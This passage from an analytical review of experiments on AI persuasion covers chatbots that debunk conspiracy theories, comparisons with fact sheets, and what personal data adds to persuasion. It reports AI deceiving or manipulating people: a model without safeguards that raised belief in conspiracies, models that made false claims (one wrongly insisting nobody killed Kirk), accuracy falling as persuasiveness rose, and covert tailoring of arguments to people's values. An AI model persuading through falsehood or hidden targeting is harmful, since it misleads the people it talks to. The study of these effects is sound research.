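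Results from visitors to the public website were more mixed. Dollman found that 61% of visitors ended less sure of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% ended more sure. The most common single pattern was to start and finish at 100. The website has no control group, so these percentages cannot show what effect the conversations had. Its users were also unusual in that more had doctorates than had ended their education at high school, and some were probably joking.

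### The correction

*Science* issued its expression of concern in June 2026 over the inconsistent screening and the stray rows in the public dataset. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying none of the conclusions would change. It also quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who said he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College.

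On 29 September 2026 the researchers added corrected files to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Corrected screening leaves 748 participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, a total of 2,094, compared with the 2,190 believers counted in the original abstract. The main analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The archive's summary still reports a reduction of about 20% that remained two months later, but it doesn't give corrected differences in points. The 16.8 and 12.3 above are therefore the original figures and may change slightly.

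*Science* does not seem to have published a formal correction as of early October 2026, so for now the corrected analysis rests on the researchers' own account and on data that anyone can check. The errors concern who belonged in the sample and don't affect the interpretation of the experiments. Interpretation is the harder problem, because a comparison with chat about cats and dogs cannot show which part of the conversation caused the effect.

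### Which parts of the conversation matter

People might defer to a chatbot because they think a machine is neutral, relax because it is patient and polite, or give in because it writes so much. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by removing one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants, one group had nearly the same conversation as in the 2024 study, and each of the other groups had it with a single change.

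| Version | What changed | Participants | Reduction in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 333 | The standard for comparison |
| Just-the-Facts | The model's instructions were to inform, not to persuade | 127 | Survived |
| No Facts | The model had to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning, while still saying that the theory was false | 129 | Substantially smaller |
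| Concise | The model wrote replies about half as long | 137 | Survived |
| Overt | Participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | Survived |
| Adversarial | Participants thought of the exchange as a debate | 131 | Survived |
| Abstracted Summary | The statement that participants rated left out their specific evidence | 164 | Survived |
| Belief-First Rating | Participants gave their first rating before elaborating on their evidence, not after | 137 | Survived |

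The finding that the effect "survived" is imprecise. The researchers calculated that groups of 150, compared with a baseline group of 350, would give them an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved the effect. Most of the groups ended up slightly smaller. The researchers would probably have detected the loss of something essential, but they could easily have missed the loss of a feature that contributed a fifth of the effect.

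The Abstracted Summary group addresses the earlier worry about the model's summaries. If people had conceded only that their particular evidence was wrong, their ratings of a statement without that evidence should have changed much less.

The Just-the-Facts group received relevant facts and counterarguments from a model that was not trying to persuade them, and their belief still fell. Responsive counterarguments can therefore persuade people even when nobody intends it, which matters for whether developers could remove persuasion from a chatbot while keeping its answers.

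For the No Facts group, only the instructions to the model had changed. The model still knew what each person believed and why, and it could respond with sympathy or a story, but it could not dispute the reasons with evidence. The comparison shows that evidence and argument matter a great deal. It does not show that the evidence has to address the person's own reasons, because no group received good evidence about another person's reasons. The experiment also had no group that chatted about an unrelated subject, so some of the drop in belief in the No Facts group may be the slight decline that happens whenever people with high ratings answer twice, rather than an effect of what the model wrote.

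A second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer model GPT-5.2, did include an unrelated chat. It also tested whether a conversation was necessary by giving some participants the usual dialogue and others a single message that the model wrote in response to their reasons. The reduction also held with the single message. Back-and-forth exchange therefore seems unnecessary, at least with a strong model that has the person's reasons before it writes.

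The researchers also had language models rate each conversation for 16 strategies, such as citing evidence, building rapport and telling stories. Belief fell further in conversations with more factual argument. This is weaker evidence than the experimental comparisons, because people whose reasons are easier to refute would get more facts from the model and also have more cause to change their minds. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* reports that when asked at the end of the first experiment, people who felt persuaded overwhelmingly cited the rational, evidence-based approach. They may be right, but most people would rather believe that evidence persuaded them than that the chatbot's charm did.

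Another preregistered experiment, reported in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), tested whether AI persuades people because they defer to machines. An AI wrote the replies to all 955 participants, but some believed they were talking to a human expert. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the conversations lowered belief in conspiracies whichever they believed. This counts against deference to machines as the explanation, though participants may still have deferred to someone they thought was an expert.

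An argument can persuade people with reasons they take to be good even when those reasons are bad or the evidence is false. In the three experiments of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), GPT-4o discussed a conspiracy theory with 2,724 people who were unsure about it. A version without its usual safeguards was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it.

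### Election fraud and the person's values

In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tried the same approach on the belief that fraud had changed the outcome of the 2020 US presidential election. Nearly nine in ten participants had voted for Donald Trump that year. The two most relevant measures here are agreement that fraud had changed the outcome and confidence in a summary of the participant's own claims about the election.

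The second experiment, with 598 people, compared a conversation in which the model answered the person's reasons, one in which it had to disagree without using facts or argument, and a debate about cats and dogs. In the preregistered analysis, the two conversations about the election had similar effects on agreement that fraud had decided it. Compared with the pet debate, agreement fell by 2.8 points when the model answered people's reasons and by 3.3 points when it only disagreed. Answering people's reasons also lowered confidence in their own claims by 3.1 points, while disagreement alone did not change it.

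Disagreement alone may have nudged people on a question they had not thought about in detail, but the model apparently had to address a person's explanation to shift their belief in a claim they had explained and defended. However, the version without evidence ran on GPT-4o and the version with evidence ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which could account for some of the difference.

The first experiment, with 1,170 people, added a version that received the participant's values as well as their reasons. Participants had described their values in an earlier answer, and the prompt told the model to fit its arguments to those values without revealing that it knew them. By the definitions used here, this adds trait-based targeting to responsive counterargument, and it brought no detectable gain. On the general question, the version with reasons alone lowered belief by 2.5 points more than plain disagreement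 did, and the version with both reasons and values lowered it by 2.0 points more. The paper's primary analysis gives somewhat larger effects and a 1.3-point gap in favor of reasons alone, which could easily be due to chance.

These effects are much smaller than those in the 2024 study, where the beliefs of participants who thought there was fraud in the 2020 election shifted by about 10.6 points. The samples and questions differ, and the earlier estimate covers only participants who chose this theory. Still, people who share a belief with most of their political party may be harder to persuade than the 2024 average suggests.

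### Dialogue against a fact sheet

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), published in *PNAS* according to New Atlas, compared AI conversations with a good printed summary of the facts. It did so in the days after two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first experiment had 472 people with conspiratorial views of the event, and the second had 1,042.

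Half of the participants argued with a Google Gemini model for at least five rounds, which took about seven minutes. A quarter read the 15-item fact sheet, and the last quarter debated cats and dogs with the model. Everyone rated a summary of their own theory and answered standard questions about the event. The table shows how far belief fell compared with the pet debate. The paper reports how much more belief fell after the dialogue than in each of the other conditions, and the fact sheet figures are the difference between those two results.

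| Belief | Event | Dialogue | Fact sheet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own theory | Trump | 7.0 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| | Kirk | 7.5 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| There is a cover-up or conspiracy | Trump | 7.0 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| | Kirk | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| There are hidden factors behind the event | Trump | 7.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| | Kirk | 7.6 | 1.4 | 5.4 |

The claim that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective as the fact sheet matches the first two rows. The ratio is less exact than it sounds because the fact sheet's effect, which it divides by, was very small. If the fact sheet had lowered belief in people's own theories about Kirk by two points instead of one, the ratio would have halved. The difference between the two effects is more stable, at 5.6 points for Trump (confidence interval 1.5 to 9.7) and 6.5 points for Kirk (3.4 to 9.5).

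The fact sheet did comparatively better on the standard questions, especially after the attempt on Trump. One possible reason is that the summary of a person's own theory often contains their own evidence, which gives a conversation that answers it the most room to outdo a fact sheet. The researchers did not test whether the ratios differ, and with 96 people in the first fact-sheet group, the pattern could be due to chance. The conversation also raised trust in the official account of the Kirk killing, but not significantly more than the fact sheet did. After the attempt on Trump, it did not raise trust in the official account.

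More people quit the dialogue than the other tasks. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit the dialogue, compared with three who quit the pet debate and none who quit the fact sheet. The researchers counted everyone who quit as not having changed their mind. They then ran a stricter analysis, which assumed that the people who quit were the ones least likely to change their minds. Under that assumption, the dialogue kept its advantage over the fact sheet in the Kirk experiment, but the advantage was no longer certain in the Trump experiment.

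The conversations worked even though the model had little information. After the attempt on Trump's life, almost nobody knew anything about the gunman's motives, and the model relied less on facts than it does with older theories. It more often asked questions or argued that an incomplete account is not evidence of a cover-up. That argument is another undercut, because it accepts that officials have not explained everything but denies that this implies a plot. A model can therefore use it before investigators have published any findings. The lack of information could also lead to errors. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly insisted that nobody had murdered him.

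Some effects may have carried over to later events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, a Secret Service agent spotted a second gunman hiding on Trump's property. Of the believers from the original experiment, 270 answered questions about the new incident, and the odds of thinking the truth would stay hidden were about half as high among those who had argued with the model. The Kirk experiment did not replicate this. When a gunman attacked a Michigan church a few weeks later, belief in a conspiracy about that attack was almost the same whether or not people had argued with the model. Those who had argued with it scored 3.3 points lower on conspiracy theories in general, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had come back to answer.

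### Why a prepared rebuttal can miss

The average effect of a fact sheet is taken over both readers whose reasons it answers and readers whose reasons it doesn't. Suppose a sheet answers the main reason of one reader in five, and those readers move by 10 points while the others don't move. The average effect is two points, so someone who saw only the average might conclude that facts hardly affect believers. A conversation that answered everyone's main reason, with facts no better than the sheet's, would have an average effect of 10 points.

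How often this happens depends on how widely believers' reasons vary. Hadoux and colleagues had a menu of well over a hundred arguments about student fees, yet people often found that none of the listed reasons was theirs. Reasons for believing conspiracy theories probably vary at least as much, since believers add their own observations and whatever they have read online. A sheet with more facts would address more people's reasons, until it became too long for people to finish.

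Research on older kinds of debunking gives this explanation some support. Stasielowicz's meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, pools 273 effects from 56 samples and 27,996 people. PsyPost reports that effects were larger when the arguments addressed the specific belief the questionnaire measured. Checking details such as dates and numbers also worked better than general calls to be skeptical. But "specific" here means specific to the theory. An article against vaccine myths, for example, is not tailored to any one reader's reasons for believing them.

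Prepared texts can also do better than the fact sheet did. WashU (2026) tested short AI-written articles about five election rumors on 4,293 registered voters, some of whom read one before reading an article that promoted the rumor. They ended up 0.55 points less confident in the rumor, on a 10-point scale, than people who had read about remote work instead. That is roughly five or six points on a 100-point scale, close to the effect of the conversations about Trump and Kirk, even though the articles were not tailored to the individual. But the articles had an easier task, because they only had to stop belief from rising among ordinary voters, while the chatbot had to lower it among people already convinced.

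In an earlier experiment by Altay and colleagues (2022), a chatbot arguing that genetically modified food is safe persuaded people no better than a list of the same arguments. This fits the invented example above. If the list answers most readers' reasons, they can find the relevant answer themselves, and a chatbot that selects it only saves them from having to look for it.

Answering a person's stated reasons may even be the wrong choice. When Dollman argued to DebunkBot that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, he found it too ready to debate point by point on his terms. He found it most convincing when he asked for the single most damaging piece of evidence against the theory. People's stated reasons are not always why they hold a belief, and a model that answers only those reasons may never mention its best evidence.

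### The comparison that would isolate responsiveness

The fact sheet about the Kirk shooting described what was known about the event, while the model argued against a particular theory of it. The conversation probably also contained more information. On DebunkBot, most of the model's messages exceed 400 words, while most users write fewer than 50. *Just the Facts* makes some of these differences seem less important, because the effect persisted with shorter replies and with a single message in place of a dialogue. The model may still have done better than the fact sheet because it answered the person's reasons, or simply because it made a good case against the person's theory.

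An experiment could separate these by swapping replies between believers. Take two people who think that the government staged the attacks of 11 September, one because of the jet-fuel argument and the other because of suspicious share trading. The model writes a reply to each. A random draw then decides whether the two receive their own replies or each other's. If r is a person's reason, r′ is another believer's reason for the same theory, and m(r) is the reply that the model writes to r, then

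effect of answering the person's own reason = E[fall in belief | m(r)] − E[fall in belief | m(r′)]

Over many pairs, the two groups read equivalent sets of texts, so the length, number of facts, quality of writing and theory under attack are the same on average. Only the match between reader and reply differs. Suppose belief falls by 12 points after people read the replies written for them, nine after swapped replies and one after an unrelated text. The replies written for them then lower belief by 11 points more than the unrelated text does. Answering the person's own reasons would account for three of those points, and a good case against the theory would account for the other eight.

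The replies should be single messages, because in a conversation the person would object that they had never mentioned share trading, and the model would adapt. They should also not begin "You mentioned that…", or the experiment would partly measure how annoyed people are by a chatbot that misremembers what they told it. Omitting the phrase could weaken the effect, though, since feeling heard may contribute to it. The experimenter should pair people whose reasons really differ. If both had raised jet fuel, the swap would change almost nothing, and responsiveness would appear to make no difference.

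None of the experiments above made this comparison. Costello, Rabb and colleagues suggest that future studies vary the degree of tailoring, among other things. The second experiment in *Just the Facts* comes closest in form, because its single tailored messages could have been swapped between participants without changing anything else in the procedure, but everyone who received one received their own.

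The benchmark *A Thousand Faces* applies a similar idea to the model's side of the exchange. It gives several invented characters the same facts but different reasons for disagreeing, like the two reluctant campers, one of whom needed a better tent and the other a fairer share of the chores. Other recent benchmarks test whether a model can infer hidden facts about the person it is talking to, while this one can test whether the model's argument addresses that person's particular disagreement. A model that gives every character the same argument should therefore do well with some and badly with others. Because the characters are invented, the benchmark can't measure how much further a real believer moves when a model answers the right reason. Measuring that requires the swapped-reply experiment.

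## How much knowledge of a person's traits adds

Testing how much knowledge of a person's traits adds is simpler than swapping replies between believers. Researchers give a model information about the people in one group but not the other, then compare how much each group's views change. Several teams have done this or something similar, and the gains they reported range from none to apparently large.

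### The matching hypothesis

The matching hypothesis holds that a message persuades more when it fits the recipient's personality, values or motives. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, divide personalized persuasion into two steps. The persuader first has to learn the person's profile, from a questionnaire or by estimating it from Facebook likes, social media posts or credit card spending. Then somebody has to write a message to suit that profile. Software could already estimate profiles before ChatGPT, but people still had to write the messages, which language models can now do.

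Profiles can include several kinds of traits. The most common personality measure is the Big Five, which scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Regulatory focus describes whether someone pursues goals mainly by seeking good outcomes or by avoiding bad ones. Moral foundations describe how much weight someone gives to loyalty, care, fairness, purity and authority. Many studies use only demographics and political affiliation.

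Matching helps only if people with different traits respond differently to the same messages, and differently enough to change which message works best on them. Let g(m, t) be the average number of points by which message m moves people with trait t. Then

gain from targeting = E[maxₘ g(m, t)] − maxₘ E[g(m, t)]

where both averages are over the traits in the population. In the first term everyone gets the message that works best on people like them. In the second, everyone gets the single message that works best overall.

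Suppose that half the public is extraverted. A lively message moves extraverts by 9 points and introverts by 7, and a quiet message does the reverse. Either message alone would move the public by an average of 8 points, and matching the message to the person would raise that to 9. If the system misjudged a quarter of the people, the gain from matching would fall from one point to half a point. Suppose instead that the lively message moves extraverts by 10 points and introverts by 8, while the quiet one moves everybody by 7. The two groups still respond differently to the lively message, but matching gains nothing because that message works best for both.

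The easiest way to give a model information about a person's traits is to include it in the prompt. Matz and colleagues used instructions as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic." Developers can also train a model on past conversations and the participants' profiles, so that it can learn which replies worked on whom.

### Advertisements and other static messages

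The early experiments mostly used static messages written by models now several generations old, so their results are best treated as historical. Matz and colleagues ran four studies with a total of 1,788 participants and concluded that ChatGPT's personalized messages were significantly more influential than non-personalized ones.

In the first study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements. GPT-3 had written one advertisement in each pair for people high on a trait and the other for people low on it. Participants marked which was more effective on an 11-point scale, then filled in a personality questionnaire. Openness, conscientiousness and extraversion scores predicted which advertisement people preferred, but agreeableness scores did not. The same three traits predicted preferences in a repeat with 471 people, though less strongly. Someone one standard deviation more extraverted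 than average leaned 0.29 standard deviations further toward the advertisement written for extraverts. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements to fit different personalities did not significantly change the matching effects.

This design compares a message that fits the person with one written for the opposite sort of person. In the invented example above, the matched message beats the mismatched one by two points but beats the best generic message by only one. An advertiser's realistic alternative to matching is a good generic message, so the design can make matching look more valuable than it is. Another limitation is that participants judged which advertisement was more effective, and a person can do that without becoming more likely to buy the phone. Matz and colleagues measured effectiveness in other ways in their third and fourth studies.

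Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, began with real political advertisements. They picked ten from a pool of 1,552 that had run on Facebook in the UK, and used a language model to score how well each would appeal to people high in openness. Two groups, of 440 and 804 people, rated how persuasive the advertisements were and answered questions about their own openness. The researchers then calculated

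matching score = |z(openness of the person) − z(openness of the advertisement)|

where z is the distance from the average in standard deviations, so a lower score means a closer match. The score predicted how persuasive people found an advertisement, even after the researchers allowed for the openness of the person and of the advertisement separately. The same team also had ChatGPT rewrite political advertisements to suit people's personalities. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, summarize the result as a slight advantage for the tailored versions over generic ones.

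In another experiment from this period, researchers gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and asked it to write political messages for them. The messages were persuasive, but no more so than messages written without the details. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with their critics that this result doesn't prove AI cannot improve personalized persuasion. They had tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and they thought their finding might be a lower bound.

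### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 was instructed to use these facts to choose more convincing arguments. GPT-4 responded to what the person wrote with or without these facts, so the experiment measures what knowing them adds.

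Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how much each type of opponent changed the odds that a person ended up agreeing more with the other side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
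|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81% figure compares GPT-4 that had personal data with humans who did not, so it combines any effect of the data with any advantage GPT-4 has over an ordinary debater. The effect of the data alone is the difference between GPT-4 with it and GPT-4 without it. Later writers have nevertheless cited the figure as evidence that AI can tailor its influence to the individual. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, for example, uses it to show that influence "can be individualized during the exchange".

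Because of a calculation error, both the 2024 working paper and the 2025 article reported that this comparison was statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, give the right result as a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07. They now say they cannot conclude from this comparison that personalization gave GPT-4 an additional advantage.

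Suppose that half of the people who debated GPT-4 without data ended above a certain level of agreement. At these odds, the best estimate is that about 60% would with data, but the interval runs from 49% to 69%. The experiment had only 150 debates of each kind, too few to distinguish a large gain from none.

Unlike in ordinary conversation, a random draw decided which side each participant in the experiment defended, whatever they thought about the question. Many people therefore gave reasons they did not hold, and GPT-4 answered those reasons. A good answer to an argument for school uniforms does less to persuade someone who made the argument only because the draw required it. GPT-4 might learn more about what such a person really thinks from their politics and age than from their messages. If so, the experiment would overstate how much knowing traits adds when people argue for their own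 beliefs, although it did not test this.

Arguing for an assigned side may also have affected people's opinions directly. Participants tended to move toward the side they had been told to defend, except when they debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data. The working paper suggests that they partly persuaded themselves, since they argued their own case before reading their opponent's.

It isn't clear what GPT-4 did with the data. Its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage, and its style was much the same with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data affected which issues it raised. If so, GPT-4 was using the kind of trait-based targeting that Hadoux and colleagues tried in their debates about student fees, where it had no clear benefit.

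### What personalization added in the largest experiments

The three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are large enough to detect much smaller gains. UK adults rated political statements from 0 to 100, explained their ratings in writing, and then talked with a model that tried to change their minds. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but only 42,357 different people, because some took part in more than one.

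"Personalization" refers to different information across these studies. In the first study, the personalized models received the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. That explanation contains stated reasons as defined here, and the researchers supplied no demographics or other traits. The second and third studies supplied traits: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge and trust in AI, as well as how confident people were in their opinion and how important they found the issue.

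The researchers used this information in two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, here about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. About half of the training conversations in the second study included the person's details. Reward modeling leaves the conversing model unchanged and trains a second model to predict how persuasive a reply will be. At every turn, the system drafts at least 12 replies and sends the one with the highest predicted score. When the second model is also given the person's traits, the procedure closely resembles the earlier formula for trait-based targeting.

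The table lists every comparison between a system with personalization and the same system without it. "Open" models are ones the researchers could train themselves, and "company" models are finished products such as GPT-4o. For models in the second and third studies that had no persuasion training, the table uses the researchers' general term, "personal data."

| Study | Models | Persuasion training | Information supplied | Gain in points (95% interval) |
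|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Open | None | Rating and reasons | 0.06 (−0.54 to 0.66) |
| 1, first conversation | Company | None | Rating and reasons | −0.06 (−0.77 to 0.65) |
| 1, second conversation | Company | None | Rating and reasons | 0.62 (0.23 to 1.01) |
| 2 | Open | None | Personal data | 0.25 (−0.43 to 0.93) |
| 2 | Open | Fine-tuning | Rating, reasons and traits | 0.02 (−0.81 to 0.85) |
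| 2 | Open | Reward model | Rating, reasons and traits | 0.89 (0.02 to 1.77) |
| 2 | Open | Both | Rating, reasons and traits | 0.94 (0.06 to 1.81) |
| 2 | Company | None | Personal data | −0.20 (−1.55 to 1.16) |
| 2 | Company | Reward model | Rating, reasons and traits | 0.78 (−0.60 to 2.17) |
| 3 | Company | None | Personal data | 0.77 (0.12 to 1.42) |
| 3 | Company | Reward model | Rating, reasons and traits | 0.35 (−0.32 to 1.01) |

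Each estimated gain from personalization is less than one point. The average gain is 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), giving more weight to the more precise estimates. Conversations without personalization moved people by 8.5 points, so personalization made conversations about 5% more persuasive.

Part of this result is about reasons, although it is often read as a finding about traits. The same kind of weighted average is about 0.4 points for the first study alone, where the models received only ratings and reasons, and about 0.5 for the five comparisons in which the training certainly used traits as well. The difference is well within the margin of error, and the two sets of comparisons used different models and training methods. None of the comparisons held the stated reasons fixed and added only traits. We can conclude at most that traits and reasons together added about half a point, which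 makes a large average effect of these particular traits unlikely.

The small gain in the first study is compatible with the evidence that people change their minds when a model answers their reasons. People could give their reasons during the conversation, so even the model without personalization could answer them. The study therefore measured the advantage of knowing someone's reasons before the conversation began, not the advantage of answering them.

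A similar problem affects the test of traits, because a model without a profile can still infer someone's politics or education from how they write. These experiments measure what a model gains when researchers supply traits. If a model was already adjusting its replies to traits it had inferred, it would have done so in both groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The counterfactual test could reveal this adjustment because it examines the replies.

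One prompt in these experiments came closer to asking for trait-based targeting, telling the model to recast its position in terms of the person's core moral values. In the third study, this worked 1.8 points worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers had not collected data on moral values, so the model had to guess them or ask. In conversations about election fraud, Hopkins and colleagues did give their model a description of each person's values, but they found no detectable gain either.

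### What made a larger difference

Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the model, its training, its instructions and the format, which puts the half point in proportion.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Supplying the person's details | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to an open model | 2.32 |
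| Replacing a static message with a conversation (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Replacing a static message with a conversation (GPT-4.5) | 3.60 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The figure for computation comes from the trend across models, while the other rows compare groups of participants directly. The last row shows how much post-training can matter, since the researchers believed that the two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size. Reward modeling also helped a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, roughly match the older GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points to the company models, possibly because their draft replies varied less, which gave the reward model less to choose from. Fine-tuning on successful conversations made no significant difference.

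The static messages were about 200 words long and moved people by 6 to 7 points, so conversation was roughly 50% more persuasive. Like the fact-sheet comparisons, this comparison changes several things at once. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their result contrasts sharply with an earlier, smaller study by Argyle and colleagues, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), which found that neither interaction with the AI nor customizing the message to the recipient added much to a single generic message. The studies agree fairly well about customization and disagree mainly about conversation.

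Lin and colleagues (2025) studied conversations with an AI that argued for a political candidate. According to *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, these conversations shifted people's preferences more than conventional video advertising usually does. This comparison covers the effect of the whole conversation, so it does not show how much a profile of the voter would add.

In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models that made more fact-checkable claims per conversation tended to be more persuasive. The prompt that emphasized facts led the newer GPT-4o to make more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that the number of claims per conversation, which they call information density, explains 44% of the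 variation in persuasiveness between all conditions tested, and 75% among company models.

This is good evidence that information matters, but it does not show that the number of claims is the cause. The researchers assigned prompts at random, but a prompt changes the tone and structure of a reply as well as how many claims it contains. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. A model that makes 25 claims might also persuade someone because one claim happens to answer the reason that person cares about. The researchers counted claims but did not measure whether each one addressed something the person had written.

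The more persuasive systems were usually less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, meaning that an AI fact-checker scored them above 50 out of 100. Its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. When the newer GPT-4o followed the prompt that emphasized facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. GPT-4.5's fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy was about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older one's, and reward modeling lowered the accuracy of the open models by 2.2 points.

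The false claims seem to be a side effect of making many claims rather than what persuades people. One model that was told to use fabricated information made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Persuasiveness also did not rise with the number of false claims after controlling for the total number of claims. Fine-tuning made the open models about 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive.

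The researchers also estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining everything they had tested. The most persuasive combinations moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conditions, and moved those who had initially disagreed by 26.1 points. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Between 36% and 42% of the change produced by GPT-4o in the first study remained a month later.

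### Why the results disagree

The studies seem to contradict each other partly because they use different comparisons. Matz and colleagues first compared a message that fits the person with one written for the opposite sort of person. The best-known figure from Salvi and colleagues comes from comparing GPT-4 with other people. Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain when they compared messages from the same model with and without personal details, which is the comparison that shows what the details add. The corrected comparison by Salvi and colleagues is of the same kind, as is the pooled result from Hackenburg and colleagues, and both are compatible with a small gain.

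The studies also differ in the traits they targeted and the outcomes they measured. Personality may matter for the wording of a phone advertisement, where people have little else to judge by, and much less for an argument about taxes. The political experiments measured whether opinions changed, but the early personality studies relied heavily on people's judgments of the messages, and people can feel that a message suits them without changing what they believe.

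Many of the samples were too small to detect a modest gain. For an experiment that compares two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where d is the true gain and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the gain. If σ is 25 points, a gain of one point requires 2 × 7.84 × 625 = 9,800 people per group. A gain of three points requires about 1,100, because the number falls with the square of the gain.

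Adjusting for people's initial ratings reduces these numbers, because much of the variation in final opinions exists before the experiment begins. If the adjustment reduced the standard deviation to 16 points, detecting a one-point gain would require about 4,000 people per group, and detecting a gain of 0.43 points would still require about 22,000. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure an effect that small because they had more than 91,000 conversations.

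With 150 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is about 8 points or more. If the true gain were one point, the chance of a significant result would be about 6%, and any significant result would have to show a difference of at least 5.7 points, several times the true gain. Small experiments can therefore produce both null results and impressive ones when the real effect is small and the same everywhere. The early gains may still be real, but one significant result from a small sample is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

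### Richer profiles and longer acquaintance

A few demographic facts describe a person poorly, so a fuller profile might add more than half a point. Salvi and colleagues expect that personality traits and moral values would probably have stronger effects than the demographics they used. Some research from 2026 uses richer information but doesn't measure persuasion in live conversations with people. Park and colleagues built profiles from users' old Reddit posts and predicted which comments had already changed those users' minds. The benchmark *A Thousand Faces* uses invented characters with detailed histories.

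Simulated people are a questionable substitute for real ones in a test of matching. Suppose one language model plays a conscientious person and another tries to persuade it. Both models have learned from similar text how conscientious people supposedly think, so the character may respond to the tailored argument because it fits the stereotype. Real people who score high on conscientiousness vary much more, so matching could look better in the simulation than in practice.

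Long acquaintance with a person could affect persuasion differently from a richer questionnaire. A chatbot that someone has used every day for a year could have a record of which arguments, examples and tones changed that person's mind before. It could then use that person's own past responses instead of relying on how people with similar traits respond on average. The user may also have come to trust or like it. The experiments above provide almost no evidence about this, because their conversations lasted minutes and the model had no history with the participants. A proper test would follow people for months, let the chatbot remember past conversations for a randomly chosen half of them, and then compare how much it changed each half's views on a new question.

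Targeting a person's emotional state is also largely untested. The profiles in these experiments contained survey answers such as age, education and party. Fear, loneliness and exhaustion can change within hours, and a system that detected them could choose when to make its argument as well as how. Researchers cannot simply frighten people or make them lonely to measure how much easier they become to persuade, although they could study conversations with people who already feel that way. The soothing reply in the jet-fuel example relies on a guess about the person's fear at that moment, and we cannot infer how well such a reply would work from the small average gains from demographics.

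## Whether a model can converse without answering reasons

Experiments so far suggest that an AI's replies change people's minds mainly through the facts and arguments in them, and that knowing a person's traits adds little on average. A developer who wanted a less persuasive chatbot might therefore try to stop it from answering people's reasons. According to one argument, this would spoil the chatbot, because conversing requires answering what people say.

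### The inseparability argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A coherent reply depends on what the other person just said.
2. When what they said is a poor reason for a claim, a relevant and truthful reply bears on that reason.
3. Such a reply is a counterargument, and it shifts belief even if nobody intends it to persuade.
4. Therefore, removing responsive counterargument damages conversation.

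The classic support for premise 1 comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people understand each other by assuming that every speaker is cooperating. Cooperative speakers follow four kinds of maxim. They say as much as the conversation needs (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), keep to the point (relation) and speak clearly (manner).

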